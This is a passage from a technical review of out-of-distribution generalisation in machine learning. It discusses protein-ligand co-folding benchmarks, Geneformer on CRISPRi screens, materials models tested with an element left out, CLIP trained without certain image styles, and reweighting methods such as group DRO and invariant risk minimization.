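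A known site with a new ligand is therefore an easier test than a new site with a new ligand. That is only part of the explanation, because most failures on Runs N' Poses also happened in fairly familiar pockets. How densely the training data cover a pocket probably matters too, and Mac1 had far more examples than most proteins. But more examples do not guarantee better predictions. Boltz-2 had a later training cut-off and could have learned from more Mac1 structures, yet it did worse than the other two co-folding models.

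The models did poorly on cases that were rarer even within Mac1, such as those in which the ligand makes the protein change shape. AlphaFold 3 predicted the change in 4 of 19 cases where the protein's backbone twists and in none of the 20 where a loop swings open, though it often still placed the ligand correctly.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether AlphaFold 3 could separate molecules that bind to three other proteins from molecules that docking had wrongly ranked as promising. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random binder scores higher than a random non-binder, so guessing gives 0.5. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores had AUCs of 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for docking. These molecules were far more varied than the Mac1 ligands. But docking had selected most of them, and AlphaFold 3's confidence score estimates how accurate its predicted structure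 is, not whether a molecule binds, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of its poses.

### Newer models on the least familiar complexes

Overall scores on Runs N' Poses have risen. *Pearl* (2025), the technical report on a commercial model, gives the model a success rate of 85.2%, against 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, counting the best of five predictions. The overall score mostly reflects familiar complexes. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a version of the benchmark without very common ligands, has 2,073 complexes, with only 76 in the lowest bin and 477 in the highest. Doubling success in the lowest bin from 25% to 50% would add less than one point to the overall score. Walters points out that Pearl improved on earlier models but still did sharply worse on unfamiliar complexes.

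Results for the lowest bin itself come from two sets of tests, which disagree somewhat about AlphaFold 3.

| Model | Success in the 0–20 bin | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Protenix-v1 | 21.1% | Jang and colleagues |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | Jang and colleagues |
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | Jang and colleagues |
| AlphaFold 3 | 23.3% | Isomorphic Labs |
| IsoDDE | 50% | Isomorphic Labs |

Jang and colleagues tested only 90 ligands, so AlphaFold 3's 28.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 39%, and the first three models may not differ. Their method, which averages the internal tables of several models, raised Protenix-v1's count by four ligands and ESMFold2's by one.

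IsoDDE is a much larger improvement. Its developer, Isomorphic Labs (2026), announced that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest complexes, and Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, gives the percentages from the company's technical report. One of the successes was a ligand in a pocket that is closed until the ligand binds. Poor results in the lowest bin are therefore not a fixed limit of learned models. IsoDDE removed about a third of the failures, but it is proprietary, and Scientific American reports that outside scientists can only guess how it works.

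This secrecy also affects the similarity scale, which measures distance from the PDB. Pearl's developers added synthetic structures generated with physics-based methods, and they had not disclosed the source of those structures when Walters wrote. If a model has extra training data, a complex in the lowest bin may be much closer to that data than its similarity score reflects.

More data of the usual kind seems to have widened coverage without improving predictions outside it. Boltz-2 has a later training cut-off than Boltz-1, which added over 25,000 archive entries to its training data. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes newer than both cut-offs, measuring similarity separately against each model's training data. More of the test complexes were similar to Boltz-2's training data, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 was not discernibly better than Boltz-1.

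### A new gene or a new experiment

In cell biology, a test case can be new in more than one way. A CRISPRi screen reduces the activity of many chosen genes, one per cell, and measures how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, used such screens to test Geneformer, a model pretrained on single-cell data. They kept its parameters fixed, used it to turn each cell's gene activity into 768 numbers, and trained a small model to predict from those numbers how strongly the experiment had affected the chosen gene.

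They first tested on 93 genes that were absent from training but came from the same screen of human embryonic stem cells. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the test set's average, and negative for anything worse. Geneformer's numbers scored 0.150, and random numbers scored −0.015 under the same procedure. The representation therefore held some information about new genes, but not much.

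Shoeibi and Yousefi then applied the model, which had passed a held-out-gene test, unchanged to two screens on other human cell lines. They had fixed their models and analysis before looking at these results. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which would be 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse, was −0.139 on one screen and −0.267 on the other. Random numbers ranked the genes better than the model did on both screens.

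Part of the original success may have come from the design of the experiment. Measured effect strength tends to be larger when a screen contains more cells for a gene. In the first screen, a simple model given only the number of cells reached an R² of 0.43 on validation genes. A model given four measures of the overall size of the response reached 0.26, and adding those measures to the cell-count model raised its R² by only 0.002. For the other two screens, Shoeibi and Yousefi recalculated effect strength with fixed numbers of cells. If the model had relied on traces of cell number, it would have lost that cue. They do not claim this as the explanation, and the screens also differed in other ways, including the cell type and how the researchers averaged the control cells.

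They also found that in the published data for those two screens, a column with the expected name measured a different quantity, how widely gene activity had changed across the cell. If they had scored the model against that column, failure would have shown only that the two quantities differ.

A model can transfer to a new cell line. Shoeibi and Yousefi cite work by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in which a linear model trained on one of these two cell lines made useful predictions for the other. That model predicted the response to a gene change, whereas the task here was to judge the strength of the change from the response, so the result does not show that a linear model would have succeeded here.

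### Leaving out an element

Materials science has the largest collection of held-out-group tests, and most of them turned out to be easy. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 of them on three databases of computed properties. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, which indicates how stable the compound is. In each test, the training data left out every material with a certain feature, which could be one element, a whole row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry.

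On the main database, a neural network called ALIGNN had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the omitted elements, even though the training data contained no example of how the omitted element bonds with anything. A much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. When a whole row of the periodic table was left out, ALIGNN still had an R² of 0.95 to 0.97 for the fourth, fifth and sixth rows.

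This is largely because the models represent an element by properties such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons. An omitted metal then lies between its neighbours in the periodic table, so the model can interpolate. The effect does not need much data. Li and colleagues made a set of about 1,200 structures containing only the six elements from chromium to copper. Leaving out one element at a time gave an R² of 0.87 to 0.93, close to the 0.93 from a random split.

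A language model that used text descriptions of the crystals had no such advantage, because it processed each element as another word. It performed well on a random split but was the worst of the models in most tests that left out an element. It performed much better when the tests left out types of crystal. Omitting iron therefore produces a mild gap for one model and a serious one for another, even though the same materials are missing.

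Omitted symmetry classes were even easier to predict. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every omitted space group, the finest of the standard symmetry classes. A slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one with nearly the same arrangement of atoms, so the training data still contain similar crystals after all the cubic ones are removed. Li and colleagues also grouped crystals by structure, and results mostly remained good, with the lowest R² being 0.86 for one family of alloys.

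The models clearly failed on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds, and R² was negative for the first two. Some of the error was a consistent bias, since every model predicted energies that were too high for hydrogen and fluorine compounds. A bias alone can make R² negative. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and every prediction is 0.6 too high, the ranking is perfect, but R² is 1 − 0.6²/0.5² = −0.44. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so they could still be useful for ranking. Correcting the bias would be easy, but it requires some labelled examples from the omitted group.

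Li and colleagues found no simple property that would have predicted these failures. The three elements attract electrons strongly or sit at the edge of the periodic table, but so do chlorine and caesium, which did not cause similar failures. The amount of training data left after removing an element also explained little. Their analysis of the errors suggested that the cause was chemistry rather than crystal structure, meaning that the relation between composition and energy learned from other elements did not hold for these three.

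They then examined where the test materials lay in the space of material features. In most tests, the training data covered that region well, but in the tests with poor results, most of the test materials lay outside the region the training data covered. In these tests, more training data or longer training improved predictions little and sometimes made them worse. Averaging over all the tests would hide this and make larger training sets seem more helpful for new materials than they are.

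### Choosing a measure of similarity

A label such as "new element" or "released after 2021" is a poor guide to how far held-out data are from the training data. New data can also be distant when nobody has left out a named group. Li and colleagues cite work in which models did badly on a newer version of the database they had learned from.

Measuring similarity to the training data is better than trusting a label, but the result depends on which features are compared. AlphaFold 3's developers treated proteins as new if less than 40% of their sequence matched a training protein, and used a similar cut-off for ligands based on chemical fragments. Škrinjar and colleagues found complexes that passed one of these tests even though their pose and pocket were nearly the same as those of a training complex. Sequence similarity had the same weakness for RNA. A useful measure has to compare the features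 that determine the answer, and for drug binding that means the arrangement in the pocket.

The Runs N' Poses score requires the drug's true arrangement in the pocket, which is what the model is supposed to predict, so a chemist can't calculate the score for a new drug. Distance in a space of input features, as in the materials study, can be calculated without knowing the answers. But like the divergence in the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, it can't detect a change in the relation between input and answer.

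In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tried to judge reliability without reference to the training data. They measured how closely 25 predictions of the same complex agreed. For each pose, they took the distances to the three most similar other poses, capped each at 2 ångströms and divided it by 2. The score is 1 minus the average of these values. If every pose's three most similar poses are 0.4 ångströms away, the score is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

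Across seven co-folding models, this score separated correct from incorrect top predictions with an average AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for a standard confidence score. It also did better than every tested measure of similarity to the training data, including the one from Runs N' Poses that uses the true pose. The 25 predictions differed by 0.3 ångströms on average when all were right and by 3.1 ångströms when all were wrong.

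Low agreement is therefore a good warning sign for a chemist with a new molecule, but only if the model's wrong predictions differ from one another. If a model puts an allosteric ligand in the main pocket in the same pose 25 times out of 25, the agreement score will be close to 1 even though the prediction is wrong.

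## Image models trained on controlled mixtures

Natural groups usually differ in several ways. The people recorded on sleep machine C, for example, were much older than the others, so leaving out that machine also left out an age group. Image researchers can often avoid this problem because they can choose which kinds of picture go into the training data and keep almost everything else the same. If they leave out sketches and accuracy on sketches falls, the missing sketches are the likely cause.

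### Leaving out some kinds of dog

The BREEDS benchmark of 2020 was an early experiment of this type. Santurkar and colleagues started from ImageNet, whose photographs have a thousand detailed labels such as "bloodhound" and "papillon". They combined these labels into broader categories using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. WordNet puts some things that look different together, such as umbrellas and roofs, which it counts as "coverings", so they first rearranged it by hand to group things that look alike.

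The researchers randomly assigned half of the detailed classes within each broad category to training and the other half to testing. In one task, a model learned "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, then had to recognise Great Pyrenees and papillons as dogs. All the photographs came from the same collection, so a change in how they were gathered could not explain a drop in accuracy.

The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a standard image network. For the last column, the researchers retrained only the network's final layer on labelled photographs of the held-out kinds.

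| Task | Kinds per category in training | Accuracy on familiar kinds | Accuracy on held-out kinds | Held-out kinds, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 broad categories | 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| 30 narrower categories | 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| 17 categories of living things | 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| 26 categories of objects | 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points on the held-out kinds. Retraining the last layer recovered 58% to 81% of the lost accuracy, so the rest of the network had already learned features useful for classifying them. Networks trained entirely on the held-out kinds did even better, so the drop was not simply due to those photographs being harder to classify.

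The size of the drop depended on which kinds were missing. Compared with a random split, accuracy on the held-out kinds was higher when Santurkar and colleagues held out close relatives of the training kinds, and considerably lower when they held out more distant ones. Accuracy on the training kinds hardly changed.

People doing a simpler version of the task lost little accuracy on the new kinds. They looked at photographs from two unnamed categories and sorted new photographs into one or the other. The best network beat them on familiar kinds but did worse on new ones. This comparison somewhat favours people, because they had already seen many kinds of dog. Some of the object categories are also rather loose. In one task, the network trained on digital watches and stopwatches, then had to classify a parking meter as a timepiece.

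### CLIP and its training data

In 2021, OpenAI's model CLIP seemed to handle unfamiliar images much better. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them as learning together from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that an image's embedding is similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other images' captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a lion", and picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

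CLIP could therefore classify images without labelled examples for the task, and it recognised sketches and paintings far better than models trained on ImageNet. Many researchers took this as evidence of transfer to unseen distributions. This view is still common. For example, *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) credits models like CLIP with strong domain generalisation.

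CLIP's training data came from the web, which contains many captioned sketches. In 2022, Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness came mainly from which data it was trained on, rather than how much data there was, the use of captions or the training objective. They did not establish which property of the data was responsible. CLIP might have learned to recognise objects in any style from varied photographs, or it might have been trained on many drawings.

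### Removing drawings and paintings from web data

To separate these explanations, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) trained CLIP models only on photographs from the web. Some of the same researchers had previously removed only close copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP still did well. However, that training set contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures.

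This time the researchers removed the whole style. They started with about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and labelled 19,000 of them by hand. They labelled an image natural if it kept fine texture, a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, and ambiguous if it had elements of both or neither. They used most of these labels to train programs that sorted all the images. The programs accepted an image only if their confidence was above a threshold at which they were right 98% of the time on a validation set. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left nearly two-thirds of the 200 million unused.

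They also cleaned the test sets, since some supposed paintings and clipart were photographs. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for models trained on about 57 million images each.

| Training data | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

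Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The second row is the best comparison, because the random images also include many ambiguous ones. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

Dataset size made little difference to the gap. On most rendition tests, a model trained only on natural images was about 40% as accurate as one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images, whether that number was 4 million or 57 million.

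CLIP's success with drawings therefore depended largely on having trained on drawings. But some of its ability transferred from photographs, since random guessing would score below 1% on these tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The 17.8% figure may somewhat overstate the transfer, because the sorting was imperfect. If 2% of the 57 million images were not natural, the training data still contained about a million such pictures.

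This experiment removed sketches, paintings and clipart at once, so it could not test whether a model that had learned from several other styles would recognise images in a missing one.

### Four training mixtures and one test

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this with DomainNet, a collection of images showing 345 classes of object in six styles: photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quickdraw (rough doodles). They chose 15 of the classes for testing, including lion, banana, candle and tractor.

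For each test style, they trained CLIP models from scratch on four mixtures. With sketches as the test style, these were:

- **Natural only:** photographs of all the classes.
- **Style left out:** photographs plus every other style, but no DomainNet sketches.
- **Partial, low diversity:** photographs plus sketches of the other 330 classes.
- **Partial, high diversity:** photographs, every other style, and sketches of the other 330 classes.

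Kempf and colleagues tested every model on sketches of the 15 chosen classes, with all 345 class names as possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.3%. For comparison, they also trained models on the fourth mixture with sketches of the 15 classes added. They kept the datasets for each test style about the same size by removing images whenever they added others, although the natural-only set was slightly smaller. Each figure in the table is an average over three training runs.

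| Training mixture | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Style left out | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Partial, low diversity | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Partial, high diversity | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| Reference: test classes included | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

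Training on other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, although these models were trained on no DomainNet sketches. The gain covers about 43% of the difference between the natural-only result and the reference. The improvement on clipart was similar.

Diversity helped much less for the other styles. It raised accuracy by about two points on infographics and not at all on paintings, perhaps because paintings often have as much detail as photographs, so photographs already cover much of what the model needs. On quickdraw, accuracy reached only 4.8%, compared with 51.5% when the training data included doodles of the test classes. The results show a large benefit for only two of the five styles, although Kempf and colleagues conclude that diversity is essential for generalisation.

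The choice of added styles also mattered. When the researchers added styles one at a time, clipart and paintings improved accuracy on sketches considerably, while infographics and quickdraw improved it little or slightly reduced it. Sketches were the most useful addition for accuracy on clipart. Adding styles similar to the missing one thus helps most, just as neighbours in the periodic table helped with the missing metals in the materials tests.

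The remaining gap closed gradually as the researchers added images of the test classes in the test style. For most styles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of images added. For quickdraw, the first few images made the most difference.

### When partial exposure is worse than none

Training on sketches of 330 classes did not help models recognise sketches of the other 15. Adding these sketches to photographs left accuracy on sketches about the same, and adding them to a diverse mixture lowered it from 30.1% to 28.1%, a drop only slightly larger than the variation between training runs. The clearest loss was for clipart, where accuracy fell from 20.3% with photographs only to 17.1% when the training data also included clipart of the 330 other classes.

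Kempf and colleagues suspected that models were learning to assign every sketch to one of the 330 classes, because every DomainNet sketch in the training data belonged to one of them. This shortcut works throughout training but fails on every test image. For example, a model might prefer "tiger" to "lion" for a sketch of a lion, because its training data included sketches of tigers but only photographs of lions.

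To check this, they replaced the sketches of the 330 classes with another collection's sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers.

| Sketches in training | Accuracy without other styles | Accuracy with other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Of the 330 other possible answers | 19.2% | 28.1% |
| Of objects outside the list of answers | 27.1% | 36.9% |

Accuracy rose by eight or nine points. In another experiment, the researchers kept sketches of outside objects in the mixture, and accuracy improved steadily as they removed classes that were also possible answers.

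These results support the shortcut explanation, but they don't show that the models stopped learning the shortcut. A model may still associate sketches with the objects it saw in that style, but this can't produce a wrong answer if those objects aren't on the answer list. The two collections also differ in their images and range of objects, so the overlap may not account for the whole improvement.

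The effect also depends on the other training data. When the starting photographs came from CC12M, a larger web collection, adding partial exposure to a diverse mixture raised accuracy slightly, from 51.2% to 51.7% on sketches and from 46.1% to 48.7% on clipart. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC12M. Those images would also explain why the supposedly natural-only model scored 48.3% on sketches with CC12M, compared with 19.5% in the main experiment.

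Without the other styles, partial exposure was more consistently harmful. With the same image network, it led to lower accuracy on both sketches and clipart than no exposure did, for all three photograph collections tested. With two other networks, it slightly raised accuracy on clipart.

A few examples from an otherwise missing group can therefore mislead a model if they cover only some of the possible answers. For instance, if a hospital contributes only scans of sick patients, a model might learn to associate that hospital's scanner with disease.

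### Shared features

The models could learn from doodles, so their low accuracy on quickdraw needs another explanation. In the diverse mixture with partial exposure, they recognised about half of the doodles from classes whose doodles they had trained on, but fewer than 2% of those from the other 15 classes.

Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions were causing the failure. DomainNet has none, so they had written simple ones, half of which named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion". Naming the style could encourage a model to embed all doodles close together and away from other pictures of the same objects. When they used only neutral captions, such as "an image of a lion", the final embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other styles. But accuracy on the unseen classes stayed below 1%, so bringing the final embeddings closer was not enough for the model to recognize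 those classes.

For each class and style, they then found the neurons (the network's basic units) that contributed most to the image network's prediction, and the earlier neurons that influenced those most. These neurons form a circuit, a path through the network for a particular task. Doodles (the quickdraw style) shared fewer important neurons with other styles, and their circuits were less similar. They scored 0.218 on a measure of circuit similarity, compared with 0.268 for the other styles. Intermediate features were also less alike.

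This suggests that the network processed doodles partly on a separate path. Such a path can learn to recognise classes that appear as doodles in the training data, but it can't use what the network has learned about lions from photographs and paintings.

The styles that did transfer provided related evidence. The researchers split the final embeddings into simpler features and counted how many of the most important features for a class were the same in different styles. Training on the diverse mixture instead of natural images increased this overlap by 7.1 percentage points for clipart and 4.1 for sketches.

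All of this evidence is correlational. Kempf and colleagues conclude that sufficient sharing is crucial for transfer, but they did not force a network to share features and then measure whether accuracy improved. Doodles were also the only style that clearly failed, so something else about them, such as how little detail they contain, might have caused both the separate path and the poor accuracy.

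Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, give a mathematical reason why sharing could help. Suppose a network's embedding of a picture is the sum of two parts, one for the object and one for the style. The difference between a sketch and a photograph is then the same for every object, so

embedding(lion, sketch) = embedding(lion, photo) + embedding(cat, sketch) − embedding(cat, photo)

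The right-hand side contains no sketch of a lion, so a network with this additive structure could place such sketches using combinations it has already learned. Uselis and colleagues proved that when the structure holds exactly, two combinations for each object and each style are enough to handle the rest. With ten objects and ten styles, that is 20 of the 100 combinations.

The researchers tested when networks learn an additive structure, using simple, mostly artificial images that varied in properties such as colour and shape. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the training data included more combinations or more values of each property, but not when they included more images of the same combinations. The networks learned the additive structure only when the training data were highly diverse. The tests favoured the networks, because the researchers chose the best stage of training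 by accuracy on the unseen combinations.

CLIP seems to have only part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues found that predictions from its features for new combinations were better than chance but far from perfect. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* found that CLIP's performance on pictures of objects that never occur together in its training data was predictable from how often the individual objects appear there. This suggests that coverage still matters when the exact combination is new.

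### Making a trained model forget a style

Retraining a large model without one style is very expensive. *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses unlearning, a cheaper method that alters a trained model to remove some of what it has learned.

The researchers attached a small classifier to CLIP's image network and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise. At the same time, they adjusted the image network to make the two indistinguishable, so that its features would carry less information about DomainNet images. To preserve CLIP's other abilities, they also continued training it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images. They gave a control model the same training on captioned images without the unlearning.

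| Test images | Original CLIP | Extra training only | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet quickdraw | 12.1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| DomainNet clipart | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet sketches | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |

Unlearning lowered accuracy on DomainNet sketches by about 12 points compared with the control, but by less than one point on ImageNet-Sketch. It also lowered accuracy on DomainNet photographs by seven points. The model had apparently lost some of its ability to recognise DomainNet images rather than forgotten sketches as a style. Son and colleagues describe the method as an approximation of unseen data, and these results suggest it is a rough one. Removing a style before training gives much stronger evidence.

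They also trained the original CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets. The more a dataset differed from ImageNet, the less this training helped, and on the most distant datasets it made CLIP worse. The correlation between distance and results was −0.76 when distance was measured from images and class names together, but only −0.10 when it was measured from images alone. Style is therefore only one way a new set of images can differ.

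### Larger models and other kinds of group

The models in these controlled experiments are small by current standards. Kempf and colleagues used between about half a million and 10 million starting images, and even their best models recognised only about half of the sketches. The gap stayed stable as the number of images grew from 4 million to 57 million, which is some evidence that the effect of leaving out a style persists with more data, but doesn't establish what would happen with billions of images.

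Tests of newer models are consistent with a continuing weakness, but they don't control the training data. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested six leading models that work with both images and text, using three two-dimensional transformations of each picture. Whatever their size or design, the models did well on natural images and much worse on sketches, symbols and unfamiliar scripts. Poor coverage in the training data could be the cause, but so could the lack of familiar detail in a symbol. *SenseBench* (2026) tested 29 models and found that general ones were better at judging the flaws typical of ordinary photographs, while those specialised in satellite images were too closely fitted to the flaws in such images.

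More varied training appears to help larger models as well. *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026) gave ordinary colour images many different artificial appearances. Training on the altered images improved the performance of all five models tested on real kinds of image that this added training had left out. However, the models' original training may have included some images of those kinds.

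All the controlled experiments in this section also keep the correct answer the same across groups. For example, a sketch of a lion is still labeled a lion, and a papillon is still labeled a dog. A model can therefore succeed by finding features that all the groups share. But in some problems the correct answer changes between groups, as when proteins bind different stretches of DNA in different types of cell. A model that relies on shared features could then apply the old answer to a group where it is wrong.

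## Training methods meant to stop dominant groups from deciding the model

The image experiments changed the training data. That is often impossible because nobody has collected examples from the missing group, so many researchers have kept the data and changed the training objective instead. Pooled training minimises

q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + q_D L_D

where each L is the model's average loss on one group (its error, as training measures it) and each q is that group's share of the data. Some methods replace the shares with other weights, and others add a condition that the model has to meet in every group.

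### Giving small groups more weight

The simplest change is to weight all groups equally. Reweighting does this by multiplying each example's loss by a weight, and resampling does it by drawing examples from every group equally often. In the two-slope example, counting each small-group example nine times gave the groups equal weight.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Its objective is to minimise the largest group loss, max(L₁, …, L_D), instead of an average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a version for large neural networks. In its simplest form, every group starts with the same weight, and each update has three steps:

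1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a step size.
2. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model a little to reduce the weighted loss.

In the two-slope example, pooled training left the slope at 0.8, where the loss is 0.04 on the large group and 3.24 on the small one. With η = 0.5 and starting weights of 0.5, step 1 gives 0.5 × e^0.02 = 0.51 and 0.5 × e^1.62 = 2.53. Step 2 divides these by their sum to give weights of 0.17 and 0.83. The gradient of the weighted loss is then 2.93, so an update with step size 0.1 lowers the slope to 0.8 − 0.293 = 0.51. The small group's loss falls to 2.27 and the large group's rises to 0.24. Further updates bring the slope towards 0, where both losses are 1.

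Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually matches the label. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

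| Dataset | Pooled training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between one and four points. Weighting the groups equally worked nearly as well on the image data but failed on MultiNLI, where it put too much emphasis on a rare group and reduced accuracy on the others.

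These gains depend on stopping training before a large network fits every training example. Past that point, every group's loss is close to zero, so weighting the groups' losses differently has little effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained that far on CelebA, group DRO and pooled training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO scored 88.3% and pooled training 25.0%.

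Models also tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples from those groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is an adjustable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by three points.

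### Choosing which groups to weight

Both methods need someone to define the groups, and the obvious definition can be useless. Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) by training 306 models on four datasets. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose the training images so that the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test images, pacemakers and diagnosis were unrelated.

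The other datasets had the same structure, with a misleading attribute like the pacemaker and a second attribute like sex. The next table shows accuracy for the value of the second attribute on which the models did worse, averaged over group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (pooled training) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |
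| Misleading attribute × label | 77.9% |
| Both attributes × label | 79.2% |

Balancing the sexes did not help because pacemakers still matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of all images. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis removed this correlation. A researcher who saw a gap between men and women and balanced the data by sex would have missed the cause of the gap. The drop from 70.5% to 69.4% could be due to chance, but grouping by the second attribute alone lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments across all methods and datasets.

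Alloula and colleagues also calculated how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test distribution. Models generally performed better when the two were closer, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. The calculation is possible only when the test distribution is known, which is rare in practice. A small share of wrong group labels mattered much less than the choice of groups, and results got noticeably worse only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

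Having many groups makes the problem harder even when the groups are defined correctly. Joshi, Xue and colleagues trained over 5,000 models for *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) and found that all the methods they tested performed worse as the number of groups or classes grew. On a dataset with 16 groups, balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 29.3% to 69.9% but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 79.1%.

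### Why weights do not reach an omitted group

Every group in these experiments had at least some training examples. Weighting a group that has no examples has no effect, and group DRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data.

Weighting can still help an omitted group that resembles a neglected one. In the two-slope example, pooled training gives a slope of 0.8 and group DRO a slope of 0. If an omitted group has a true slope of −0.8, close to the small group's, pooled training has an error of 1.6² = 2.56 and group DRO 0.64. But if its true slope is 1.2, close to the large group's, pooled training does better, with an error of 0.16 compared with 1.44 for group DRO.

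### Looking for a rule that holds in every group

Invariance methods try to learn from differences between training groups. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. A cow's shape is a reliable sign in both countries, but the link between cows and grass varies, so it may not hold in a third. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method that looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every training group.

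Their worked example predicts a number Y from two features. The first, X₁, is a cause of Y, and the second, X₂, is an effect of it:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ also has variance v, which is 10 in one training group and 20 in the other.

| Features used | Best formula when v = 10 | Best formula when v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ only | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
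| Both | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

The best formula stays the same from group to group only when it uses X₁ alone. Pooled training, with equal numbers from each group, learns 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂ because its mean squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for X₁ alone. In a new group where X₂ is stuck at 100, perhaps because a sensor has broken, the pooled formula is off by about 94 on average, while the formula that uses only X₁ works as before.

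Reweighting the two groups cannot produce the X₁ formula, because the coefficient of X₂ stays between 0.91 and 0.95 whatever the weights. Arjovsky and colleagues showed that, under standard conditions, minimising the largest group loss, as group DRO does, amounts to choosing some set of group weights, so group DRO cannot produce the X₁ formula here either.

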